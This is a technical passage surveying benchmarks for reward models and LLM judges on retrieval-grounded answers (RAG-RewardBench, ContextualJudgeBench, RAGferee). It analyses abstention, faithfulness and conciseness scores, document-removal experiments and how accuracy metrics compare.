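Many reward models are weak at judging citations. Averaged over all the models, accuracy is about 10 points lower on the citation pairs than on the helpfulness pairs, and the overall leader, the 70B Skywork model, scores only 68.1% on citations. Self-taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B has the best citation score, 76.5%, although it ranks only fourth overall and is unremarkable on helpfulness. Its lead over the Skywork model on citations is probably real, since the margin of error with 361 pairs is about 5 points.

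On conflicting documents, the four best scores all come from models with 70 billion parameters, perhaps because larger models remember more facts.

Scores on harmlessness range from 94.2%, for Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, to 12.9%. A score of 12.9% is far below chance, so that model must favour the more harmful answers fairly systematically. Length is a partial explanation. The worse answers in the XSTest pairs average 409 tokens and the better ones 193, so a model that favours long answers would tend to choose wrongly. But XSTest supplies only 65 of the 155 pairs, and the other 90 are privacy pairs. Llama3-Athene-RM-8B is right on 36 of the 155, and even if all 36 were privacy pairs, it would still be wrong on 54 of the 90.

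Training data may explain more of the spread. All six Skywork models on the list score at least 75% on harmlessness, and the Skywork preference set includes safety pairs. Harmlessness also affects the overall ranking more than the size of the category suggests. If the Athene model had scored 90% on harmlessness and the same on everything else, its overall score would have risen from 65.1% to about 72%, moving it from 24th place to fifth.

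Jin and colleagues also tested, as implicit reward models, nine language models that other groups had fine-tuned to answer from retrieved documents, such as Self-RAG and ChatQA. The models scored between 50.9% and 54.8% overall, on average less than a percentage point above the models they were fine-tuned from. The fine-tuning evidently did little to improve their ability to rank such answers, at least when the ranking is derived from their probabilities.

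### ContextualJudgeBench and its order of criteria

A single overall preference leaves it unclear what should happen when one answer is more faithful and the other more complete. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, settle this with a fixed order of criteria:

1. If one answer abstains and the other doesn't, the better one is whichever fits the documents: an answer if they contain the information, an abstention if they don't.
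2. If both give an answer, the more faithful one wins.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are also equally complete, the more concise one wins.

To see whether people judge this way, Xu and colleagues looked at 411 pairs of summaries that annotators had rated both overall and on separate criteria. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89% and had less irrelevant information in 74%. In the 301 pairs where both summaries were equally factual, the preferred summary was more complete in 91% and more concise in 79%. The order reasonably summarises those annotators' priorities, though other users might well rank brevity higher.

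The benchmark has 2,000 pairs in eight groups of about 250. Five groups cover question answering and three cover summarisation, which has no abstention pairs. Where suitable human annotations existed, Xu and colleagues paired answers that people had rated very differently on the relevant criterion. Otherwise, they had a language model write or alter one of the answers.

For abstention, they took 250 answerable questions and had a model write a plausible excuse for not answering each one. One question was how to add a line break in a cell in Excel for Mac. The documents list the keyboard shortcuts, but in the bad abstention the model declined on the grounds that they don't cover different software versions. For another 250 questions, whose answers aren't in the documents, a model wrote both a proper abstention and, when told not to decline, a specific answer. One of these questions was how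 much lower the largest lake in New Hampshire lies than Lake Kanasatka. The documents give no elevations, but in the bad answer the model supplied two from memory and subtracted them.

The faithfulness pairs combine human-labelled errors with answers that a model wrote to be unfaithful. One question is whether Star Wars was a book or a film first. According to the document, the novelisation came out in November 1976 and the film in 1977, so the right answer is the book, although many people would guess the film. A model made answers less complete by leaving out some of the cited passages and padding the rest to about the same length, and less concise by inserting quotations from the documents.

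Xu and colleagues kept the two answers in each pair similar in length, except in pairs that test conciseness, where this is hardly possible. In the question-answering pairs that test conciseness, the better answers average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281.

### Results by category

Xu and colleagues tested 20 generative models (11 trained judges and 9 general chat or reasoning models) and gave them all the order of criteria in the prompt. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (*RAGferee*, 2025) tested four existing discriminative reward models on the same pairs. The table reports pairwise accuracy for the discriminative models and consistent accuracy for the generative models. These metrics have different chance levels, so each column should be compared with its own.

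| Category | Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | InternLM2-20B | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance level* | *50* | *50* | *50* | *25* | *25* | *25* | *25* |
| Answering is right | 92.8 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| Abstaining is right | 8.0 | 23.2 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 72.8 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 60.8 | 48.0 |
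| Faithfulness, summaries | 62.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 64.4 | 53.2 | 48.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| Completeness, summaries | 72.9 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 63.7 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 41.4 |
| Conciseness, questions | 52.5 | 43.5 | 28.6 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 44.7 | 21.6 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 48.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 36.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 59.4 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 55.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 39.6 |

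The discriminative models judge faithfulness clearly better than chance, but they choose the less faithful response in about a quarter of the question-answering pairs and more than a third of the summary pairs. The length of the source texts may explain some of that difference, since they average 414 tokens for the questions and 1,754 for the summaries. All the summary errors are ones that people identified, whereas a language model deliberately wrote many of the errors in the answers, which may make those easier to spot.

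Conciseness scores are close to chance or below it. For prompted models, this is largely due to the instructions. When Xu and colleagues told the models to judge only conciseness, DeepSeek-R1's score on the question-answering pairs rose from 20.4% to 82.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 15.7% to 90.6%. These models can evidently recognise the shorter answer. When given the full list of criteria, they probably treat the extra quotations as a gain in completeness and decide on that basis.

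The Skywork and InternLM2 models are discriminative reward models, which take no such instructions, so their input did not specify that brevity was a criterion or that it ranked last. Their low scores here may reflect different criteria for a good answer. RAG-RewardBench even favours the more detailed answer in its helpfulness example, where the better response to a question about one man's rank adds a list of promotions, although that prompt did ask for detail.

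The generative models sometimes make the correct choice for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six models' explanations of their correct choices and check whether the models had used the intended criterion. When only choices based on that criterion counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop was on completeness and conciseness, while the models usually used the right criterion for abstention and faithfulness. This result depends on GPT-4o's reading of the explanations, and the explanations may not reflect how the models actually chose.

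Voting didn't help much either. A majority of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because their verdicts agreed only slightly more often than chance. Taking ten verdicts from the same judge also made little difference.

Long texts seem to make judging harder, mainly when the source text and the answers are both long. Six of the stronger generative models averaged 64% consistent accuracy on pairs with more than 1,000 tokens of source text and very short answers, but only 21% when the answers were also longer than 256 tokens. But conciseness pairs have the longest answers, so this drop may be due as much to the type of judgement as to length.

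### The abstention result

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 prefers answering to abstaining about equally often whether or not the documents contain the information. Each category has 250 pairs of one answer and one abstention. The model preferred the answer in 232 pairs when the documents did contain the information and in 230 when they didn't, so it scores 92.8% where answering is right and 8.0% where abstaining is right.

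Let a be the percentage of answerable questions on which a reward model prefers the answer, and b the percentage of unanswerable ones. It is right on a% of the first group and (100 − b)% of the second, so its average is

(a + 100 − b) / 2 = 50 + (a − b) / 2

For the 8B Skywork model, a is 92.8 and b is 92.0, which gives an average of 50.4%. A model that always preferred the answer, always preferred the abstention, or chose at random would be expected to score 50%. The average rises above 50% only if a is greater than b, and the difference here is 0.8 points, far smaller than the sampling error of about 5 points. These results give no sign that the model distinguishes between documents that contain the answer and documents that don't.

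The other discriminative models do slightly better or worse. The 27B Skywork model averages 56.0% and InternLM2-20B averages 57.8%. InternLM2-7B scores 78.8% and 12.4%, an average of 45.6%, so it preferred the answer more often when the documents lacked the information than when they contained it. The two groups of pairs have different questions and writers, so a − b only roughly measures how much the documents influence the score.

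o1 behaves differently. In the order of presentation that suited it better, it scored 97.6% where answering was right and 54.0% where abstaining was right, an average of 75.8% against a chance level of 50%. It clearly responds to what the documents contain, though it still accepts an unsupported answer almost half the time.

Xu and colleagues report a much higher score, 59.2%, for the 8B Skywork model on cases where abstaining is right. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the model's whole row in their table is identical to DeepSeek-R1's. Their score for the 27B model, 20.8%, is close to the 23.2% that Coman and colleagues found.

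Changing a judge's prompt can reverse its preference between answering and abstaining without making it more accurate. Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative judge, mostly favoured answers, scoring 74.4% where answering was right and 26.4% where abstaining was right. When Xu and colleagues told it to judge only whether an abstention was justified, it mostly favoured abstentions, and the scores became 8.4% and 88.4%. Its average fell from 50.4% to 48.4%.

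RAG-RewardBench gives a far more favourable picture of the same discriminative models. Guessing would score 50% in both columns:

| Reward model | Abstention pairs, RAG-RewardBench | Abstaining is right, ContextualJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 8.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 82.9 | 23.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.4 | 31.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.4 | 12.4 |

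How the pairs were built probably explains most of this. Jin and colleagues paired ordinary model outputs by their scores, which doesn't ensure that only one answer in a pair abstains. The two answers also often come from models of different strength. In the example about "I Bet", GPT-4o-mini wrote the abstention and the smaller Mistral-Nemo wrote the guess, which hedges and admits that the documents don't support it. A reward model could choose correctly there just by preferring the better writing.

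In ContextualJudgeBench, a language model wrote both answers in each unanswerable pair. The good and bad answers have almost the same average length (64 and 63 tokens), and the bad answer is specific and includes reasoning. This isolates the decision to abstain much better. The test may also be harder than everyday use, because the model was told to make the bad answers specific. But during reinforcement learning, a policy could learn to produce such confident answers if they scored well, so the harder test is more relevant to training.

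RAG-RewardBench's abstention category also lacks a matching set of questions on which abstaining would be wrong. A reward model that always favoured abstaining would therefore score well on it, and a policy trained with that model would decline to answer far too often.

### Why o1's 55.3% and Skywork's 59.7% can't be ranked

In the ContextualJudgeBench results, the best generative model, o1, averages 55.3%, and the best existing discriminative model, the 27B Skywork model, averages 59.7%. The Skywork model's score is higher, but o1's is consistent accuracy, which is a stricter measure.

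A common adjustment for different chance levels measures how far each score lies between chance and perfection, but it overcorrects in o1's favour. It puts o1 40% of the way (30.3 of 75 points) and the Skywork model 19% (9.7 of 50), making o1 appear about twice as good. The 25% chance level used for o1 assumes a judge that guesses afresh each time. A judge that guessed once and kept its choice when the order changed would score 50% on consistent accuracy without any skill.

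Xu and colleagues report one more number that makes a fair comparison possible. o1 was right in at least one of the two orders on 68.3% of pairs. If c is the share of pairs right in both orders and d the share right in at least one, then

average accuracy over the two orders = (c + d) / 2

because a pair that is right in both orders belongs to both shares, and a pair that is right in only one order belongs to d alone. For o1 this gives (55.3 + 68.3) / 2, or 61.8%. On the same measure as the Skywork model, it is therefore about 2 points ahead, which is within the sampling error for 2,000 pairs.

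The adjustment from 25% fails because o1 usually made the same choice both times. It was right both times on 55.3% of pairs and wrong both times on 31.7%, so its choice was consistent on 87% of pairs. A judge with the same consistency but no skill would be right both times on half of those, or 43.5% of all pairs. o1 beats that by 11.8 points, the same margin by which 61.8% exceeds 50%.

Averaging accuracy over both orders also narrows the gap between Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B and o1, from 23 points to 9. The OffsetBias model has a consistent accuracy of 32.6%, but it was right in at least one order on 73.1% of pairs, so its average accuracy is 52.9%. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, the leader on RAG-RewardBench, has a consistent accuracy of 39.6%. Even if it were right at least once on every pair, its average would be 69.8%, well below the 78.3% it scored on RAG-RewardBench, where Jin and colleagues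 also averaged over both orders.

o1 and the 27B Skywork model have similar averages but aren't interchangeable. With the responses in its better order, o1 scored 90.0% on faithfulness in question answering, against the Skywork model's 76.8%, and it was much better at abstention. The Skywork model did better on conciseness, which matters less if the aim is to keep a policy from making things up. o1 also had the advantage of being given the criteria.

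### Newer judges

All these scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they don't measure how well the strongest current models judge grounded answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports newer results on ContextualJudgeBench as pairwise accuracy, where chance is 50%. Most of the open-weight models and specialist reward models it compared scored only slightly above chance overall. Many still preferred an attempted answer to an abstention when the documents were insufficient.

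In contrast to the earlier results, many of the models favoured shorter answers, so they did well on conciseness and badly on completeness, whereas the Skywork models did the reverse. The scoring method may partly explain this. The open-weight models in the comparison scored an answer by its log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. These logarithms are all zero or negative, so adding tokens cannot raise the total, and long answers are at a disadvantage unless the total is divided by the answer's length.

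Most tests of the newest general-purpose judges have used material other than retrieved documents. Norman (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers, including frontier models as of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The verdicts cover MT-Bench (a set of chat questions), JudgeBench and RewardBench, but neither of the two benchmarks for retrieved documents.

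## Do reward models use the source text when they score an answer?

A reward model can choose the better answer in a grounded pair without using the source text if that answer is also clearer, more detailed or easier to recognise as true. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much the model used the text. To measure this, researchers keep the two answers, change or delete the text, and check whether the model's choices change. General reward models use the text somewhat, but most of their success on RAG-RewardBench doesn't depend on it.

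### A scorer that ignores the source text

If a reward model's score depends only on the question and the answer, it will score exactly 50% on a test where every pair of answers appears twice, once with a source text favouring each answer. This holds however well its scores track writing quality or general factual accuracy. For example, suppose a restaurant's record gives a closing time of 9 pm, and the model ranks two descriptions, one with 9 pm and one with 10 pm. If the record changes to 10 pm, the better description becomes the worse one, but the model's ranking stays the same, so it is correct for only one of the two records.

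As with the abstention pairs, a score reliably above 50% on this kind of test means that the model uses the text.

A score of 50% doesn't prove that the model ignores the record. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the 10 pm description's score for its warm style, and 0.5 to the score of whichever description the record supports. The 10 pm description then leads by 0.3 under the 9 pm record and by 1.3 under the 10 pm record. The model prefers it both times and so scores 50%, even though changing the record moved the margin by a full point. A careful test therefore reports the margins too.

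Most benchmarks aren't balanced in this way, so a model can score above chance while ignoring the text. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* gives a clear example, using yes/no questions based on US state housing statutes. Before any training on grounded preferences, the chat model Ministral-8B almost always ranked "Yes" above "No". It was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others, an average of 50.2%. Its ordinary accuracy was higher, at 54.2%, only because slightly more than half the answers were yes.

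### Deleting the documents from RAG-RewardBench

Coman and colleagues deleted every document from RAG-RewardBench and scored the pairs again. If the documents were essential, they reasoned, accuracy would fall towards 50%. They tested four general reward models and four of their own, called RAGferee, which they had trained on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents. Each cell gives accuracy with the documents, then without them:

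| Reward model | All pairs | Helpfulness, multi-hop, citation | Harmlessness, abstention, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 67.3 → 64.1 | 70.6 → 61.8 | 61.7 → 68.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 68.7 → 65.1 | 70.9 → 62.8 | 64.9 → 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 71.6 → 67.1 | 67.0 → 59.1 | 79.5 → 80.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 74.1 → 70.0 | 70.7 → 63.1 | 79.7 → 81.5 |
| RAGferee 7B (Qwen-2.5) | 59.2 → 67.1 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 52.7 → 75.9 |
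| RAGferee 12B (Mistral-Nemo) | 60.5 → 63.3 | 63.1 → 54.5 | 56.1 → 78.1 |
| RAGferee 14B (Qwen-2.5) | 63.1 → 69.2 | 66.8 → 61.9 | 56.8 → 81.5 |
| RAGferee 24B (Mistral-Small) | 61.5 → 67.9 | 63.9 → 62.3 | 57.4 → 77.2 |

The general models lose only 3 to 5 points without the documents. The 27B Skywork model drops from 24.1 points above chance to 20.0, so it keeps about five sixths of its margin. The other three keep about four fifths.

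These shares make the documents seem less important than they are, because the totals combine losses on some pairs with gains on others. On the harmlessness pairs, the general models improve by 10 to 27 points when the documents are removed, with InternLM2-7B rising from 62.6% to 89.7%. Those pairs concern harmful requests and private information, and without documents they probably look much more like the safety pairs in general preference data. On all the other pairs combined, the models lose 6 to 7 points and keep between 63% and 74% of the margin. On the helpfulness pairs alone, they lose 9 to 12 points.

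General reward models therefore respond to the documents, but some of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to checking claims. With the documents deleted, answers still cite "document 3" or quote passages that appear nowhere in the prompt, and this odd input could lower a model's accuracy by itself. Replacing the documents with unrelated ones of the same length would be a useful control.

Small differences in setup also affect scores. With the documents in place, InternLM2-7B scored 67.3% in Coman and colleagues' test and 62.2% in Jin and colleagues' test. This 5.1-point gap is larger than the change from deleting the documents. Coman and colleagues also limited the input to 8,192 tokens, so any text past that limit couldn't affect their scores.

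### Why do the specialised models improve without documents?

The RAGferee models do worse than all four general models when given the documents, and they improve by 3 to 8 points without them. Coman and colleagues had expected models trained to use documents to do better on this benchmark. They conclude that RAG-RewardBench may mostly test general preferences between answers, and that the documents may often be irrelevant to which answer is better. They suspect this is because Jin and colleagues generated and selected the pairs entirely synthetically. They take the large changes in the RAGferee models' scores as a sign that these models use the documents.

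The results by category support that last point. On the helpfulness, multi-hop and citation pairs, the RAGferee models lose 1 to 9 points without documents, as expected of models that use them. All of the improvement comes from the other three categories.

On the conflict pairs, the RAGferee models score 37.0% to 48.4% with documents and 65.8% to 72.3% without. With 184 pairs, the lowest score, 37.0%, is clearly below chance, but the other three scores with documents are too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. The labels favour the true answer over the one in the falsified documents, so a reward model that has learned to follow the documents will often choose "Mount Glencoe" over Ben Nevis and be marked wrong. A low score here is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can check an answer against a text.

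Harmlessness changes even more, from about 50% with documents to between 81% and 94% without. RAGferee training includes pairs in which the better answer declines because the documents are insufficient. Without documents, any specific answer lacks support, so a model trained this way would tend to favour the answer that withholds information, which is the better answer in the privacy pairs. The same tendency would explain a smaller rise of 4 to 9 points on the abstention pairs.

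### General quality, memorised answers or narrow training?

There are at least two possible explanations other than Coman and colleagues'. The general models may have memorised the answers to many of the questions, and so could pick the correct answer without a document even if they use documents when they have them. The RAGferee models may also be too narrow, in which case their low scores would be due to their training and not the benchmark.

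Memorisation is plausible because many of the questions come from public collections such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It is also consistent with the results on the conflict pairs, where the 27B Skywork model scores 78.8% with documents and 78.3% without. For example, a model that has memorised the highest mountain in Great Britain can choose Ben Nevis without a document.

Memorised facts can't explain the results on abstention pairs, where the right choice depends on what the documents lack. If anything, they should lead a model to the wrong choice. One question in ContextualJudgeBench asks what mTOR stands for, with a document that never mentions it. The better response declines to answer, while the worse one correctly gives "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin", and the 27B Skywork model chose the worse one. Yet on RAG-RewardBench's abstention pairs, the two Skywork models score 72.4%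 and 75.6% with no documents. Something in the answers themselves must indicate which is better, probably the quality of the writing. For this category, at least, Coman and colleagues' explanation is better.

The specialised models do worse partly because their training data is narrow. All 4,000 pairs come from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, and Coman and colleagues filtered out harmful queries, so the models had no direct training on harmful requests. The narrow data may also be why they trail most of the general models by a few points on the helpfulness, multi-hop and citation pairs. But it can't explain why the general models keep most of their accuracy without documents.

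A better experiment would use invented facts. For example, it could pair two descriptions of a fictional restaurant that differ only in the closing time with two records, one supporting each description. A reward model couldn't rely on memory, because the restaurant doesn't exist, or on style, because the wording is otherwise the same. It would have to use the record to reliably score the supported description higher.

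Two further experiments on RAG-RewardBench would separate the explanations. To test whether general models choose answers from memory or by writing quality, one could replace the names and facts in the questions and answers with invented ones and delete the documents. If the models still scored near 70%, writing quality would be the reason, whereas a fall to 50% would suggest memory. To test whether narrow training caused the low harmlessness scores, one could add general preference pairs to the RAGferee training data, retrain the model, and run the original benchmark again. If narrow training was the cause, those scores should recover. The conflict scores should stay low if the model still follows its documents.

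RAG-RewardBench is currently a weak test of grounding because a high score can come from a general preference for better answers, factual knowledge or safety training. Developers using it to choose a reward model should also run it without the documents and compare the scores, preferably excluding the harmlessness and conflict pairs.

### Training without documents

Coman and colleagues also retrained the four RAGferee models on pairs without documents. Accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from 70–75% to 52–57%, which is within the range of the existing general models. On their own 500 test pairs, it fell from 77–83% to 51–55%. They conclude that preference data without the retrieved text is not enough.

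However, the experiment changed the labels as well as the input. In the original data, an answer could lose because the documents didn't support its claims. Coman and colleagues dropped this factuality criterion for the version without documents. Some of the fall may therefore come from training without pairs decided by faithfulness. Deleting only the documents and keeping the same pairs and labels would have isolated the effect of the text.

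The abstention results partly avoid this problem, since the factuality criterion had no role in labelling the abstention pairs used for training. Here are the scores on ContextualJudgeBench, again with each model's result after training with documents, then without:

| RAGferee model | Answering is right | Abstaining is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.8 → 82.8 | 66.4 → 25.2 | 79.6 → 54.0 |
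| 12B | 92.0 → 84.0 | 82.8 → 21.6 | 87.4 → 52.8 |
| 14B | 92.8 → 92.8 | 71.2 → 7.2 | 82.0 → 50.0 |
| 24B | 92.4 → 76.0 | 81.6 → 11.2 | 87.0 → 43.6 |

Models trained without documents mostly prefer an answer to an abstention, whether or not the source documents contain the information. The 14B model's scores are almost the same as the 8B Skywork model's 92.8% and 8.0%. Questions where abstaining is right account for 29% to 51% of each model's overall drop.

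Some of the rest doesn't concern the documents. The 7B model's score for conciseness in question answering fell from 73.3% to 32.5%, although a judge hardly needs a document to see which of two answers is shorter. Still, the abstention figures are good evidence that a model must use the text to judge ContextualJudgeBench's abstention pairs, unlike most of those in RAG-RewardBench.

### Tests that swap or remove other parts of the prompt

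General reward models use their prompts to some extent. *RMGAP* (2026) applies the balanced design to instructions instead of source texts. Each item has four answers in different styles, and for each answer a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery is the best answer to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one is the best answer to a request for a talk to teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would score 25% at picking the right answer out of four, or 50% in pairwise comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0%.

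*Poolwise* (2026) measures how much scores change when a random prompt replaces the real one. For the same Skywork model, this margin was 3.16 on ordinary chat data but only 0.51 when the input lacked the end marker of the chat template, the fixed formatting around a conversation. A formatting mistake can therefore make a model appear to ignore its prompt, and is worth ruling out before blaming the model's training. Neither result shows that the model can check facts, since detecting that an answer is off topic or in the wrong tone is much easier than checking a closing time against a record.

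In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model judges follow a supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. They gave 13 judges a question, a short reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong answer and repeated the test, using one candidate that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped one. A judge that relied only on accurate memory would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones.

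The results for science questions, with the wrong references drawn at random from answers of the same type, varied widely:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Judges mostly failed by rejecting candidates that matched the swapped reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so GPT-4o's 49.8% may mean that it detected the mismatch between the original answer and the swapped reference but also rejected the new answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%. Even if it rejected every candidate that matched the swapped reference, it must have accepted the original answer, which contradicted that reference, at least 27% of the time.

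Judges seem to lose accuracy on swapped references because they rely on memory. When Lee and colleagues chose a swapped reference that agreed with the judge's mistaken belief, accuracy hardly changed. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step widened the gap between its accuracy with original and swapped references from 48.7 to 66.2 points. However, a judge might reasonably suspect an error when a random reference makes no sense, and plausible wrong references lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o scoring 77.1%. The references were also short answers, not documents. Even so, the study makes the memorisation explanation more credible for older judges and much less so for GPT-5.

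*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on full source texts. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges with and without the source, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the judges' balanced accuracy was 77.5% to 79.5% with the document and 56.5% to 58.7% without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on the two kinds of claim. Without the document, each judge kept at most a third of its margin over chance, compared with about four fifths for the general reward models on RAG-RewardBench.

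One example shows why a judge needs the source to assess a system's decision not to answer. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't include it. A judge that couldn't see the passages found nothing wrong with this reply in three separate runs, but when given them, it pointed to a range of prices per square foot in the text.

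Kumar and colleagues also gave a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length, which raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge evidently compared the answer with whatever document it received. Long sources need not be an obstacle, even though Tang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at 4,000 tokens. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Running the removal test on short excerpts would show whether length is what keeps a reward model from using its documents.

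These judges are much newer than the general reward models above, and they were prompted to look for errors, while a discriminative reward model receives no such instruction. The judges' results show that language models can use a source text when judging an answer. The results for the 7B RAGferee model suggest that small reward models can too, so size alone is unlikely to explain why the general reward models use the source so little.

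## Why does general preference training fail to carry over?

General preference training makes most language models favour answering over abstaining, which explains their largest failure on grounded tasks. The smaller failures, on faithfulness and conciseness, seem to have other causes, and the evidence about them is weaker.

Six explanations are possible. The training data may contain too few cases where abstaining is right, or good chat responses may need different qualities from good grounded ones. Reward models may rely on length and style, or grounded inputs may be much longer than their training inputs. Checking an answer against a source may be too hard for models of this size. The people who labelled the data may also have given factual errors too little weight. These explanations imply different patterns of mistakes, so scoring each type of judgement separately helps to tell them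 apart.

### Too few cases where abstaining is right

Coman and colleagues attribute generative reward models' poor abstention scores to a lack of justified abstentions in the models' training data. They infer this from the scores. Counting the preference pairs with justified abstentions in the training sets would test it directly.

A comparison of models before and after preference training gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 chat models and six judges that developers had trained from them. All eight received the same criteria, including the rule that a faithful response declines when the documents don't contain enough information. The table gives consistent accuracy, so guessing would score 25%:

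| Judge | Answering is right | Abstaining is right | Conciseness, questions | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B (starting model)** | 28.0 | 43.2 | 11.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 60.8 | 12.0 | 29.4 | 38.8 | 31.6 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 74.4 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 40.8 | 32.8 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8 | 22.0 | 27.5 | 40.4 | 38.8 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B (starting model)** | 59.6 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 58.0 | 48.4 |
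| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 21.6 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-70B | 50.0 | 42.0 | 36.1 | 51.2 | 45.6 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 54.8 |

All six judges score lower than the models they were trained from when the right response is to abstain, but five of the six score higher when the right response is to answer. Skywork's training lowered the 8B model's abstention score from 43.2% to 12.0% and the 70B model's from 48.0% to 11.2%.

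These judges seem to have learned that the more informative answer is usually preferred, which is true of most chat questions, and then applied this to questions that the documents can't answer. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the training had this unintended effect. A lack of examples alone would not produce this pattern, because a judge that learned nothing about abstention should have kept roughly its original score.

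A judge's consistent accuracy can also fall because its verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Its average accuracy over the two orders equals its consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. On the abstention pairs, the 70B Llama model's average is therefore at least 48.0%. Skywork-Critic-70B has a consistent accuracy of 11.2%, so to match that average its verdict would have to change on at least 73.6% of the pairs. On the pairs where answering was right, its verdict changed on at most 17.6%. For the 8B version, the corresponding figures are at least 62.4% and at most 39.2%. There is no obvious reason for order to matter so much more in one category than in the other, so most of the drop is probably a real change of preference.

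Coman and colleagues make a similar comparison, but it mixes two measures. They report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 8.0%, down from its base model's 43.2%. The 43.2% is the Llama model's consistent accuracy, for which chance is 25%, while the 8.0% is a discriminative model's pairwise accuracy, for which chance is 50%, so the 35.2-point difference is not meaningful.

The comparison still supports Coman and colleagues' conclusion. By the same reasoning, the Llama model's average accuracy is between 43.2% (if order never changed its verdict) and 71.6% (if order changed every verdict that wasn't right both times). The drop to 8.0% is then between 35 and 64 points, so they have probably understated it. But some of the drop may come from the prompt, since the Llama model, unlike the discriminative model, had instructions about when to abstain.

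The comparison between generative judges largely avoids that problem, though the prompts weren't identical. The Skywork-Critic models gave only a verdict, while the Llama models wrote out their reasoning first. This difference can't be the whole cause, because Selene-Mini and the two SFRJudge models also wrote explanations and still lost 16 to 21 points on abstention.

By contrast, all four generative judges that Coman and colleagues trained on their 4,000 grounded pairs improved both where answering was right and where abstaining was right. Mistral-Nemo, for example, rose from 24.8% to 77.6% on the first and from 12.0% to 70.0% on the second. The better answer abstains in about a tenth of the pairs. The discriminative models they trained had abstentions in their training data too, but no documents, and still mostly preferred answers, so a model apparently needs the documents that make an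 abstention right.

At least one general judge leans towards abstaining rather than answering. Prometheus-2-7B, trained on synthetic judgements from GPT-4, scored 44.0% where abstaining was right and 12.4% where answering was right. Xu and colleagues didn't test the Mistral model it started from, so this lean could come from that model or from the training.

### Different standards for a good answer

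Chat users who ask for advice often welcome extra detail, but a grounded answer should usually be brief, cover the relevant parts of the source and cite them. Even if a reward model applies chat standards correctly, its judgments could therefore differ from the labels on a grounded test.

The effect of these disagreements depends on how the test ranks the standards. Zhang and colleagues told o3 to prefer the more concise answer only if both were equally faithful and complete, and the better-cited one only if they were otherwise equal. A reward model that favours detail would seldom lose points under these rules, because completeness ranks above concision. Disagreement about brevity and citations therefore probably explains little of the 12 points that grounded training added on *OpenGenAlign*, while disagreement about how much faithfulness matters could explain more.

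ContextualJudgeBench tests conciseness separately, and all six judges do better on it than the models they started from. They would be expected to do worse if chat preferences had taught them to favour long answers. The 8B judges score between 23.1% and 29.4%, compared with 11.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and SFRJudge-70B scores 44.7%, compared with 15.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the gain may come from verdicts that depend less on the order of the answers. Even so, preference training can't be the main cause of the judges' low conciseness scores, since the starting models score even lower.

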